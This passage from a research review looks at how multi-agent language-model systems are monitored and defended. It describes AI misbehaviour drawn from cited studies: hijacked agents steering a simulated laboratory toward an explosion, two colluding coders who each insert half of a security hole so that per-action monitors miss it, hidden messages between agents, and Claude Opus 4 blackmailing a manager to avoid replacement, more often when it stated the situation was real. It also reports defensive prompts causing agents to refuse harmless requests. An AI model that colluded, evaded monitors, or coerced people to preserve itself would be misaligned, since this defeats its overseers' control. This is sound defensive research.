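G-Safeguard also analyses the graph of who talks to whom, but it learns from labelled examples of attacks and isolates the agents it identifies as harmful, according to *SAIGuard* (2026). *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) contrasts it with BlindGuard, which learns without such labels. This difference matters because an open system rarely has examples of the next attack. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 25 methods detected agents' mistakes in simulated escape rooms. It used AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty action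 a higher score than a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best method with full labels scored 0.88 and G-Safeguard scored 0.83. The best method that learned only from normal behaviour scored 0.70, and language models given no examples scored 0.54–0.60.

These were honest mistakes, which most tests of graph detectors neglect. *CatchBench* (2026) notes that the published tests it reviewed focus mainly on agents that researchers had made malicious, rather than on harmless failures such as relying on outdated information. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how often the detectors would punish an honest agent with old data.

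Detectors may also flag the victims of an attack. In a worked example from *PropGuard* (2026), four honest agents began with risk scores of zero. After two more rounds of discussion with three attackers, their scores rose to between 0.62 and 0.93 because they had started repeating what the attackers told them. PropGuard adds a second step, in which a language model reads the messages and traces the error back to its source. In this example, it identified all three attackers and flagged no honest agents. Ma and colleagues' results suggest that tracing errors to their source is difficult in general, since the first mistake in a chain was usually harder to detect than the same kind of mistake on its own.

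### Rare attacks and unfamiliar tools

Most of these detectors have been tested only on groups in which attackers are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined 11 evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16–86% of the samples in tests that also included normal samples, and that none of the evaluations varied this share.

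Abbasi and colleagues then tested several detectors on records of agents' tool use. One, a simple statistical model, used the names of the tools and features of the agent's behaviour. Despite an AUROC of 0.879, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every real one if 2% of sessions were attacks. AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, uses a language model to judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. The next table applies the measured error rates to a population in which 1% of agents or sessions are hostile.

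| Detector | Hostile share in the test | Hostile cases caught | Honest cases flagged | Honest share of flags at 1% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelNet | 38% | 86–91% | 8–13% | 90–94% |
| Statistical model | 50% | 77% | 19% | 96% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 85% | 90% | 17% | 95% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 88% | 4% | 81% |

The last column assumes that error rates stay the same outside the test, which is doubtful for trained detectors. Detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained on one collection of records did no better than guessing on another. AlignmentCheck, which they didn't train on either collection, ranked the sessions in the second collection well, with an AUROC of 0.93. But Meta had used that collection to evaluate AlignmentCheck, so the result may be optimistic.

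Unfamiliar tools can also cause false alarms, and newcomers to open systems often bring their own tools. When Abbasi and colleagues hid all the tool names, the false positive rate rose from 19% to 66% for the statistical model and from 4.5% to 74% for a neural network that read the sequence of tools. Hiding some tool names during training kept the neural network's rate at 5–7%, so designers can avoid much of this harm if they test for it.

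Malicious agents can also adapt to a monitor. Some of the detectors relied on superficial features of the records that an attacker can influence, and only one of the 11 evaluations included attackers that adapted to the detector.

### What monitoring costs honest agents

*Private data.* SentinelNet needs full transcripts of the messages it judges, and a central watcher may read every agent's messages. The messages can include customers' details or the highest price a buyer is willing to pay. Stored transcripts are also a target for thieves. For an audit, agents can keep the text themselves and exchange only signed hashes of it. In a dispute, either party can reveal the text and use the hash to prove that it is unaltered. But a detector can't judge a message from its hash, so this protects privacy only where a later audit is enough.

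A 1.4-second check hardly delays a debate with a few long rounds. But if a system blocks every action until such a check finishes, a task with 200 actions takes almost five minutes longer. Human review can take hours or days, by which time a cheap flight or a limited offer may be gone.

*Wrongful exclusion.* The seller in the earlier example had a reputation worth £90 in future earnings. A weekly check with a 5% chance of wrongly excluding the seller costs it £4.50 on average, nearly half of the £10 a week it earns from its reputation. An honest agent that expects to be excluded sooner or later also has less reason to build a reputation.

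The statistical model that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. An agent that finds a new supplier, combines tools in new ways or questions a common belief is more likely to look like an attacker than one that follows a routine. Its owner can reduce the risk of exclusion by limiting it to familiar tools and common requests, even when an unusual approach would serve the customer better.

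## What defences cost collaboration among language-model agents

When an owner tells an agent to watch for attacks, the agent may also refuse other agents whose requests are merely odd. This lost collaboration is part of the defence's security tax.

### Measuring the tax

The simplest measurement gives the same agents the same tasks twice, with and without the defence, and leaves out the attacker:

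security tax = share of tasks completed without the defence − share completed with it.

If an attacker took part, the comparison would mix two effects, since a defence that stops an attack may also save the task.

Completion rates don't capture all the ways defences can impair collaboration. Test tasks are mostly routine, so they rarely show whether an agent has become too suspicious to accept an unusual request. Researchers can test this separately by sending unusual requests known to be harmless and counting how many the agent accepts. Agents may also complete a task only after extra messages, repeated attempts or a long wait, so a full measurement includes the number of messages and the time taken.

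### A simulated laboratory with one hijacked agent

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) simulated a chemical research facility run by seven agents, whose task was to improve the crystals of a porous material. Atlas, the project manager, assigned the work. Five specialists searched the literature, planned experiments, designed equipment, advised on chemistry and analysed data. The seventh agent, Deng, wrote the code for the laboratory robot.

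After the group had processed two messages, the researchers sent a malicious instruction to one of the five specialists, chosen at random. They excluded Atlas because it had authority over the others, and Deng because it would probably have obeyed at once without passing the instruction on. The attacker aimed to make the robot mix chemicals that would explode. A run ended when the laboratory exploded, the agents stopped writing to each other, or the group reached its message limit.

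In one unprotected run, the chemistry adviser told the modelling specialist that an urgent order now took priority. The specialist suspended the crystal project and informed Atlas, the manager. Atlas then asked Deng to prepare the robot, citing safety protocols that the chemistry adviser had supposedly confirmed, and Deng ran the code. Each agent reworded the request, so a filter looking for the attacker's original text would probably have missed the later versions.

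The researchers tested four defences, each applied to every agent. Passive instructions told the agents to watch for attempts to manipulate them and to refuse, and active instructions told them to warn the other agents as well. The other two defences were "vaccines", false memories of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. In the passive vaccine, the agent refused the request, and in the active one it also alerted the other agents. The requests in these memories were unrelated to explosions; one, for example, was to send the laboratory's microscopes to an outside address.

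For each combination of model and defence, Peigné and colleagues ran 12 versions of the malicious instruction three times each, for a total of 36 runs. They measured robustness as the share of runs that ended without an explosion.

A second experiment measured cooperation by sending six harmless but unusual requests to each of 30 agents from earlier simulations. Each agent had a history of seven messages and was given either one of the defences or none. Another model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had followed each request. This gives 180 requests per combination, or 4,500 in total, although the paper reports 5,400.

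### Results by model and defence

The first number in each cell is robustness and the second is the acceptance of harmless requests, both in per cent.

| Model | No defence | Passive instructions | Active instructions | Passive vaccine | Active vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86 / 92 | 72 / 80 | 67 / 88 | 94 / 97 | 81 / 96 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86 / 64 | 100 / 29 | 100 / 43 | 94 / 64 | 92 / 63 |
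| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 81 / 98 | 94 / 68 | 92 / 74 | 78 / 97 | 97 / 97 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 81 / 92 | 100 / 26 | 100 / 17 | 100 / 92 | 94 / 92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50 / 92 | 69 / 64 | 81 / 78 | 50 / 91 | 86 / 91 |
| Average | 77 / 88 | 87 / 54 | 88 / 60 | 83 / 88 | 90 / 88 |

The last row averages the five models. For acceptance, the paper's own averages differ from these by up to 1.2 points.

All four defences made explosions rarer on average. The two instructions also reduced agents' acceptance of harmless requests, from 88% to 54% and 60%, while neither vaccine reduced it.

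The differences in robustness are less certain than they look in the table, because the gap between 81% and 94% is only five runs. Across all models, the laboratory survived 162 of 180 runs with the active vaccine, 158 with active instructions and 138 without a defence. This is good evidence that the active vaccine helped, but not that it protected the laboratory better than instructions did. The fall in acceptance under instructions is much too large to be chance, though it was measured on only six different requests.

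### Does security have to cost cooperation?

Peigné and colleagues describe a "potential trade-off" between security and cooperation. When the four GPT-4 models were given instructions, robustness rose and acceptance fell in all eight cases.

But effective defences didn't always reduce cooperation. With the August version of GPT-4o, the passive vaccine and both kinds of instructions prevented every explosion. Acceptance stayed at 92% with the vaccine but fell to 26% and 17% with the instructions, so the instructions reduced cooperation without giving more protection than the vaccine in this test. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the instructions lowered both robustness and acceptance, while the passive vaccine raised both, though robustness improved by only three runs.

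A defence can make an agent more suspicious, better at recognising attacks, or both. An agent that only becomes more suspicious will refuse more harmless requests as well as more attacks, while one that gets better at telling them apart can refuse more attacks and still accept harmless requests. General warnings seem to have mainly made the GPT-4 models more suspicious. The vaccines may have improved recognition because they contained an example of what to refuse, but the experiments didn't test this explanation.

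The researchers also acknowledge that the vaccines faced only simple attacks. The active versions may harm collaboration more than the table shows. The second experiment sent each request to a single agent, so it couldn't measure what happens when one agent wrongly warns the rest. In one vaccinated run, the hijacked agent claimed that terrorists were using the laboratory and asked everyone to help make the chemicals safe. The other agents didn't mix anything, but they passed on the report of an emergency. In an open system, a malicious agent could send false warnings about a competitor, which other agents might then spread.

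### When refusing an odd request is sensible

The agents did not know that the researchers' unusual requests were harmless. A careful technician might check a strange request with the manager before acting on it. The test recorded only whether the agent followed the request, so an agent that asked first would presumably have counted as uncooperative. Asking barely slows the work if the manager answers within seconds. It is much more disruptive if the request comes from a stranger's agent and nobody is available to confirm it.

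Whether extra caution is worthwhile also depends on how common attacks are and how much harm they do. On average, passive instructions raised robustness by 10.5 points and lowered acceptance by 34 points. Suppose, for illustration, that one unusual request in 100 is an attack and that accepting a harmless one is worth 1. The instructions then pay only if the loss from a successful attack, L, satisfies

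0.01 × 0.105 × L > 0.99 × 0.34,

so L has to be more than about 320. A laboratory that might explode should accept that price if it has no better defence. A shopping agent whose worst mistake is an unwanted printer should not. If one unusual request in ten is an attack, the threshold falls to about 29.

Peigné and colleagues accept that following odd requests is only an indirect measure of collaboration, and suggest measuring what the whole group achieves. Their experiments didn't establish whether the agents in a defended laboratory still improved its crystals.

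### Do more capable models pay less?

The five models are now more than two years old and several generations behind. Among them, the defences did not reduce cooperation any less in the more capable models. Passive instructions lowered acceptance by 12 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 66 points for the August version of GPT-4o, the newest model in the test. Perhaps better models more thoroughly followed the instruction to be suspicious.

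Small model updates also changed how often agents accepted harmless requests. Under the same active instructions, the May version of GPT-4o accepted 74% of them and the August version 17%. An operator who has measured how much a defence reduces cooperation with one version therefore needs to measure it again with the next.

Evidence on newer models comes from Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *ORBIT*. ORBIT is an open-source framework for testing attacks and defences on groups of agents, and the models tested with it include GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers compared four defences:

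- a security prompt, which tells agents to watch for suspicious behaviour;
- a monitor, a language model that judges each action separately and can block it;
- a guardian, which does the same but also remembers earlier actions;
- a dual-model design, in which one model reads untrusted text and passes on a summary to the model that acts.

In the main coding test, several agents fixed different faults in the same software project. A compromised agent also had secret instructions to insert a security hole. In the collusion version, two agents each inserted half of the hole. In other tests, agents received requests to do something harmful in a web browser or to write malware.

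| Defence | Harmful browser request succeeds | Malware request succeeds | Compromised coder succeeds | Colluding coders succeed | Coding tasks lost when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 11% | 72% | 30% | – |
| Security prompt | 7% | 0% | 64% | 40% | none detected |
| Monitor | 10% | 0% | 12% | 30% | none detected |
| Guardian | 9% | 0% | 12% | 34% | none detected |
| Dual-model design | 9% | 9% | 48% | 24% | 9.2 points |

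Each test used the model most vulnerable to that attack, so the columns can't be compared with each other.

The monitor reduced the compromised coder's success rate by 60 percentage points without a detectable loss of completed tasks. However, it wrongly blocked at least one action in 28% of harmless tasks. The agents recovered by trying again, and the completion rate does not reflect these extra attempts. Raising the threshold for blocking removed the false alarms, but the compromised coder then succeeded in 30% of runs instead of 12%. With a given monitor, the operator therefore has to trade false alarms against missed attacks.

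The dual-model design reduced performance more and protected less against the compromised coder. Its summaries left out information that the coders needed, which lowers performance by 9.2 points (95% interval 4.5 to 14.0) whether or not anyone attacks.

The security prompt did not detectably reduce the share of tasks completed, whereas the instructions in Peigné and colleagues' experiment reduced acceptances by a third or more. Newer models may be better at staying helpful while they watch for attacks. The difference may also arise because the later test used ordinary programming tasks, which give an agent much less reason for suspicion than a strange request does. The two experiments can't separate these explanations. The prompt also barely hindered the compromised coder in the later test.

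No defence had a measurable effect on the colluding coders. In one version of the attack, the first agent moves some file-handling code into a new function, drops a safety check and leaves a comment saying that the caller will perform it. The second agent then calls the function without checking. Neither change creates a vulnerability by itself, so there is little reason for a monitor that judges one action at a time to flag either. Honest programmers also divide work between functions this way, so a monitor that flagged every such division would probably interrupt much legitimate teamwork.

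Hagag and colleagues treat the failure against collusion as a finding but present the cost comparisons only to show what their framework can measure. They also used attacks that didn't adapt to the defences, which probably makes the defences look better than they are.

### Agents with separate owners

In Peigné and colleagues' laboratory, one operator controlled all the agents and could plant a memory in each. *WeClawArena* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested a situation closer to an open system, in which each agent works for a different owner with private files, tools and rules. For example, a buyer's agent, a seller's agent and an approver's agent must agree on a purchase and record the same terms, while the buyer's budget stays private.

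WeClawArena contains 124 tasks in bargaining, bidding, travel, software, clinical work and trading. Each has one version without an attacker and four with different attacks, meant to disrupt the joint work, plant false evidence, extract private information or bypass an approval rule. The main experiment tests whether a more helpful agent must be easier to exploit. It compares eight models rather than defences, so it doesn't measure a security tax.

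| Model | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that caused the intended harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 61% | 47% | 3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52% | 30% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48% | 33% | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 15% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 32% | 25% | 29% |
| Qwen3 235B | 29% | 25% | 56% |
| Qwen3 32B | 21% | 8% | 40% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 20% | 10% | 33% |

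Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks and suffered the fewest successful attacks. It did much better on both measures than Opus 4.1, an earlier model from the same developer. The other seven models show no clear relation between usefulness and vulnerability. The eight models differ in too many ways to identify why Opus 4.7 did better, but its results rule out a fixed trade-off between helpfulness and security across models.

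In some of its runs, agents refused an attack and still cooperated. In several bargaining tasks, the attacker planted a notice with a false settlement price. The buyer's and seller's agents rejected that price and completed the deal at a legitimate one. The model was less successful in a travel task. It refused to use a forged approval number and collected fresh consent from the travellers, but then submitted the booking with the approval field empty. The booking went through, so the model still bypassed the approval rule.

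In these tests, 2,591 of 3,743 attacked runs (69%) ended without the intended harm, but the agents also completed the task in only 640 (17%). They failed the task in the other 1,951 runs without that harm, so counting only stopped attacks would have been misleading. Many of the failures had nothing to do with caution, since most models failed most tasks even without an attacker.

A language model classified each attack as a success or a failure. A second model's classifications agreed substantially with the first's, though using them would raise the average attack success rate by about three points.

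The attacks reduced task completion by between 4 and 21 points, depending on the model. A perfect defence with no side effects would recover those points, but one that itself lowers completion may not increase the total work completed. Suppose attacks lower completion by 15 points, and a defence prevents that loss but lowers completion by 9 points on every task, attacked or not. The defence increases the total only if attackers reach more than 60% of tasks. If attacks are rarer, the operator has to justify the defence by the theft, leaks or damage it prevents.

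### Trade-offs between security and usefulness

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues propose two kinds of trade-off for multi-agent systems. In a security–utility trade-off, a protective measure makes the system less useful. In a security–security trade-off, two protective aims conflict.

Researchers have measured several examples of the first kind, including the refusals in the simulated laboratory and the information lost in the dual-model design. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues measured another when they tested a defence against secret collusion, which rewrites everything the agents send to destroy messages hidden in their choice of words. In a group of agents that develop computer games together, 15 of 50 attempts succeeded fully without rewriting, compared with 4 when the rewriting ignored the context and 3 when it took the context into account. Some hidden communication remained possible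 even with rewriting.

CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection, gives a much more favourable result. It blocked nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for single agents, with comparable task performance. One model writes a plan based only on the user's request, and a second model without access to any tools reads the untrusted material. Ordinary software tracks where each piece of information came from and checks every action against fixed rules. If a web page contains a false recipient for a message, for example, the rules can stop the message from going there.

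CaMeL resembles ORBIT's dual-model design, which lost 9.2 points, so the loss from separating models depends heavily on the details and the task. Separating models is also harder when the plan has to depend on what the agent reads. Protecting whole groups of agents against prompt injection is still an open problem.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue more generally that if any teammate may be secretly malicious and observation can't reveal which one, an agent's best response may be to stop cooperating with all of them. They therefore recommend limits on permissions and resources, which reduce the possible loss even if nobody finds the malicious agent. The argument is theoretical, but the colluding coders in ORBIT show on a small scale how monitors that work well against a single attacker can miss harm.

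Christian Schroeder de Witt co-authored the list of trade-offs, the laboratory study and ORBIT. Some of the measurements supporting the list therefore come from the same circle of researchers, so independent replications would be especially valuable.

### When one protection weakens another

Researchers have done less to measure trade-offs between two security aims. Testing the same defence against several attacks could reveal them. Results from ORBIT illustrate what such a trade-off would look like. The security prompt reduced the success rate of harmful browser requests from 36% to 7%, while the success rate of colluding coders rose from 30% to 40%. This isn't evidence that the prompt encouraged collusion, because the increase was well within the range of chance and the two tests involved different tasks.

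Monitoring conflicts directly with privacy, because a detector that reads every message also exposes every message. Public keys protect agents against impersonation, but they may also help agents collude. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues point out that colluding agents can use the keys to agree on a secret code without revealing that they are doing so, and to check that a hidden message really comes from their partner. An overseer could then not expose them by sending false hidden messages.

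This concern rests on cryptographic proofs, which don't measure how often real agents would collude this way. It also gives little reason to withhold public keys, since agents can use a 2026 method to agree on a secret code without such keys.

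## How control changes the conduct of honest participants

The experiments with language-model agents mostly put the defence in an agent's own instructions. Protection can also require honest participants to register, monitor them, or let other participants fine them.

Protection can change the conduct of honest participants in three ways. It can reduce their fear of being exploited, so that people who would have held back contribute. It can require extra effort, such as filling in a form, that some of them won't make. It can also lead them to conclude that somebody distrusts them, or that breaking a rule is acceptable for anyone who pays the fine. Nearly all the experimental evidence on these effects comes from people, many of them students.

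### Penalties and the fear of exploitation

Economists study the fear of exploitation with the public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma for groups. Players can put money into a joint project that benefits everyone, or keep their money and still share in what the others contribute. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), Fehr and Gächter let players pay to reduce the earnings of others in their group. Players punished free riders heavily, and more heavily the further their contributions fell below the group's standard, although a purely selfish player would never pay to punish because it brings nothing back. This made the threat of punishment credible, and contributions rose.

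*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports a public goods game played by 1,120 students in 16 cities. Each member of a group of four received 20 tokens per round and could contribute them to a shared project. Every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member, so it cost the contributor 0.6 and raised the group's total earnings by 0.6. Each member ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed. The groups stayed together for ten rounds, and the players remained anonymous.

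In one condition, the round ended after players contributed. In the other, players then saw what each member had contributed and could give each of the others up to ten penalty points. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three. A player who contributed nothing kept 12 tokens more than if they had contributed everything, so a total of five points from the rest of the group made contributing nothing unprofitable.

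| City | Average contribution without penalties (out of 20) | Average contribution with penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Contributions fell over the ten rounds in almost every city when there were no penalties, but held steady or rose when there were. The average contribution was higher with penalties in 11 of the 16 cities, by a margin that was at least weakly significant.

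Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings, because each penalty point destroys four tokens. In Boston, the extra 8.7 tokens per player raised a group's earnings by about 21 tokens per round before penalties, enough to offset five points. In Minsk, the extra 2.4 tokens per player could offset only about one and a half points.

Cooperation may have risen because free riders feared the penalties or because honest players feared the free riders less, and this design can't separate the two. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach came closer to separating them in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), where players chose before each round whether to join a group with penalties or one without. Only about a third chose the penalties at first, but more than nine in ten did by the last rounds. Players who only wanted to avoid fines would have stayed away. Most seem to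 have needed to see the results before believing the penalties would protect them, so an operator who judged such a system by its first few weeks could easily reject it too early.

### Penalties for cooperators

In some of the cities, players also punished people who had contributed as much as they had or more, which Herrmann and colleagues call antisocial punishment. It was most severe in Muscat and Athens and mildest in Boston. The cities differed greatly in antisocial punishment but only slightly in how hard players punished free riders. Players contributed less in cities with more antisocial punishment (the rank correlation was −0.90, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites).

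Revenge partly explains why players punished cooperators. Players didn't learn who had punished them, but a free rider could guess that it was the high contributors. Players who had received more penalties in one round punished cooperators more in the next.

Antisocial punishment, which targets cooperators, seems to lower contributions more than punishing free riders raises them. In Herrmann and colleagues' regressions, each additional point in a group's average antisocial punishment was associated with 2.2 fewer tokens contributed, or 1.3 fewer after adjusting for differences between cities. Each additional point of punishment against free riders was associated with only about half a token more. These are associations, and low contributions may partly cause antisocial punishment, since cities with low contributions in the first round later punished cooperators more.

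Without penalties, students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston. Boston students contributed much more than Muscat students only when players could punish each other.

Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries where courts and police were less reliable and where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the power to punish benefits a group only if its members share strong norms of cooperation. They also think their results help explain why modern societies leave punishment to the state.

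Control is difficult in an open agent system because the participants may share neither norms nor a court. If any agent can fine or flag any other, cheats can retaliate against the honest agents that reported them, as they can with bad ratings. Requiring evidence before a penalty takes effect would remove much of this danger, but offences that nobody can prove would go unpunished.

### The effort of registering

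Laboratory experiments can't show whether protection keeps people away, because their participants have already turned up. To study this question, Hill and Shaw (2020), in *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, examined 136 wikis, websites that their readers can edit, on subjects such as video games and television series. All were hosted by Wikia, a commercial company. At first anyone could edit without an account. Then the administrators of each wiki began requiring people to create an account and log in. Creating an account required no proof of identity, so this was a very light protective measure.

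Hill and Shaw compared the eight weeks before the switch with the eight weeks after it on each wiki, allowing for the wiki's existing trend. They counted an edit as damaging if someone later undid it completely. The figures below are their estimates for a typical wiki in the week of the switch.

| | Without compulsory accounts | With compulsory accounts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging edits per week | 44 | 10 | −77% |
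| Other edits per week | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| New editors with accounts per week | 6.6 | 8.1 | +22% |

The requirement worked well against vandalism, but on the typical wiki it prevented 208 lasting edits a week along with 34 damaging ones. A stricter measure of quality, based on how long the words in an edit survive later revisions, fell by 44%. The increase in new editors is doubtful, because it came mainly from a few large wikis and more wikis had a decrease than an increase.

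Editors who already had accounts also made about 37% fewer lasting edits, although the new rule only required them to log in. Having less vandalism to repair could explain only about a sixth of the total loss, since each repair counts as an edit and 34 fewer damaging edits would save roughly 34 repairs. Hill and Shaw think that contributions from unregistered visitors prompt regular editors to correct or extend them. A barrier can therefore reduce cooperation even among people who have already passed it.

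The comparison has some weaknesses. It had no control group, and the wikis were not a random sample, because their administrators had chosen to require accounts. Eight weeks may also be too short for any benefit to the community's culture to show. The effect varied widely, with lasting edits falling on 86 wikis and rising on 50. But Hill and Shaw cite a similar result from an unpublished Wikimedia Foundation study, in which merely asking people to register lowered productivity by 25–30%.

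Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how much damage a bad contribution does. The typical wiki lost about six useful edits for each damaging one it prevented, and anyone can undo vandalism with a few clicks, so Hill and Shaw advise most such communities to stay open. In a market where a fraud costs 50 times as much as an honest deal earns, losing six honest deals to prevent one fraud would be well worthwhile.

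### Control as a sign of distrust

Some controls require no effort but can still offend. Falk and Kosfeld tested this in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006) with a game for two players, here called the worker and the employer. The worker had 120 points and could give any number of them to the employer, who received two points for each one given. Before the worker decided, the employer could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the game.

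Workers gave less on average when the employer imposed a minimum of 5 or 10 points than when the employer left them free, even though a selfish employer should always impose the minimum to prevent the worker from giving nothing. With a minimum of 5, workers gave about 12 points when it was imposed and about 25 when they were left free. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 17.5 and 23. With a minimum of 20, they were almost equal.

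Most workers who reacted badly said they saw control as a signal of distrust and a limit on their freedom to choose. They were right about the distrust, because employers who imposed a minimum expected less from their workers than employers who didn't.

Later experiments found a smaller effect. *Hidden costs of control: four repetitions and an extension* (Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner, 2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10, using 476 participants from several groups of students. Some workers again gave less under control. But this loss was mostly too small to cancel what employers gained from workers who would otherwise have given less than the minimum, so the results largely conflict with those of Falk and Kosfeld.

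Both sets of results can be right, because the total effect depends on who the workers are. Suppose six of ten workers would freely give 25 points each and the other four would give nothing. A minimum of 10 brings in 40 extra points from the four. If the minimum offends the other six and each gives 5 points less, the employer loses 30 points and still gains 10 overall. If each gives 10 less, the employer loses 60 and would have done better without a minimum. Control is therefore most likely to backfire where nearly everyone is honest and the minimum is low.

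How much distrust a control conveys probably also depends on who imposes it. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, one person decided to restrict another. If a marketplace requires the same deposit from every seller, no seller has reason to take it personally, but a buyer that requires a deposit only from some sellers signals distrust of them much more clearly.

### Fines as prices

A fine can also change what people think a rule means. The best-known example is Gneezy and Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), a field experiment in ten day-care centres in Haifa. Some parents regularly collected their children late, so a teacher had to stay behind. Six centres introduced a small fine. Late arrivals there roughly doubled and stayed at that level after the centres abolished the fine.

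Parents who arrived late had been imposing on a teacher's goodwill, but after the fine was introduced they seem to have treated lateness as a service they could buy at a low price. By the deterrence condition, a large enough fine would presumably have made them punctual. A small fine can be worse than none because it replaces a sense of obligation with only a weak incentive.

A fine may also cover only some of the ways to cheat. *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas* (2006), by Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, found that a sanction could leave the group worse off when people had another way to defect, especially if they didn't expect the others to cooperate. If a marketplace fines late delivery but can't measure quality, agents may deliver on time by doing careless work.

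### Trust after a sanction ends

Sanctions can also change what participants believe about each other. In *Undermining trust and cooperation* (2006), Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues argue that a sanction suggests to people that others cooperate only out of self-interest. When they removed a sanction, participants who had experienced it trusted their group members less than participants who had never experienced one. The sanction also reduced cooperation where trust was high at the start.

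This could happen even if nobody takes offence. Suppose 80% of a market's members are honest and the other 20% cheat whenever they can get away with it. Without sanctions, a partner that passes up a good chance to cheat reveals that it is honest. With effective sanctions, every partner behaves well, so members can't tell who is honest. Even after a hundred deals with the same partner, a member can still only estimate an 80% chance that the partner is honest. If the sanctions then end, members know less about each other than they would if there had never been sanctions.

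Chen, Pillutla and Yao found in two laboratory experiments that cooperation fell after they removed a system of rewards and punishments. A moral appeal raised cooperation as much as the rewards and punishments did, and the increase was more likely to last. Changes in people's trust that others would cooperate explained part of the difference. A moral appeal would not stop a malicious participant.

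Having sanctions may also make people want to keep them. *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system* (2005), by Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues, reports that people who already had a sanctioning system were more pessimistic about what the group could achieve and supported keeping the system whatever feedback they received. An operator who introduces strict penalties for a trial period may therefore be unable to restore the earlier level of trust.

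Despite these side effects, sanctions generally increase cooperation. Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange (2011) combined nearly 200 estimates from earlier research and found this effect for both punishments and rewards. This is compatible with the findings on lost trust, since most experiments measure cooperation while the sanction is in force, and the loss of trust becomes visible mainly when the sanction ends or covers only part of people's conduct.

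### Reactions of owners

In an open agent system, agents do the work, but their owners usually decide whether to deploy them, in which markets, and with what instructions. Control can affect owners and agents separately. The evidence from people applies most directly to owners, but none of these experiments involved people deploying agents, and a firm's purchasing department may react differently from a student or a volunteer editor.

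An agent can fill in a registration form in seconds and won't abandon it because it is tedious. But steps that need the owner, such as showing a passport or paying a deposit, may discourage people as much as before. The loss among Hill and Shaw's established editors could also recur, because a registered agent gets less business if fewer others join.

An owner who only sees a notice that somebody has checked the agent may well feel less insulted. Treating fines as prices could be more of a problem with agents than with people. A parent may still feel embarrassed about arriving late, but an agent told by its owner to minimise costs may deliberately deliver late whenever the fine is less than the saving.

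### Reactions of language-model agents

Language models learn from human writing, so they may imitate human reactions to control, including offence and revenge, but different models may react in opposite ways. Few experiments have studied how models react to control.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had language models play a public-goods game in which they could choose between a group with penalties and one without. People playing a similar game gradually moved to the group with penalties, but the models varied. Some reached a high level of cooperation and kept it, while others wavered, cooperated less over time, or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened. Some conventional models cooperated well, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 cooperated poorly. The ability to punish was therefore not enough to make capable models cooperate.

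*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) compared groups of agents with and without the option to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. The option raised payoffs for agents running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not for those running Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. As with the students in Boston and Muscat, the same rule had different effects on different populations. These models are now old, so their ranking is weak evidence about current models.

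The reasoning models in the gossip experiments cooperated only when others would hear about it, which suggests that being watched can improve an agent's conduct. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch and colleagues, 2025) describes a more extreme case, in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a manager in a simulated company to avoid being replaced. It blackmailed the manager in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. This is only a correlation, because whatever made the model suspect a test may also have affected its decision. The result also concerns harmful conduct, so it does not show whether monitoring makes an honest agent less helpful.

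Berdoz and colleagues' warning and Peigné and colleagues' security instructions both reduced cooperation, but they told the agents to distrust others. Falk and Kosfeld instead measured how people react to being distrusted, and there is hardly any evidence on how language-model agents react to that.

Mulder and colleagues' finding about removed sanctions may apply only to agents that remember. An agent that starts every task with an empty memory can't carry distrust over from an earlier period, but one that keeps notes on past partners might. Its owner might too, by leaving cautious instructions in place long after the sanctions end.

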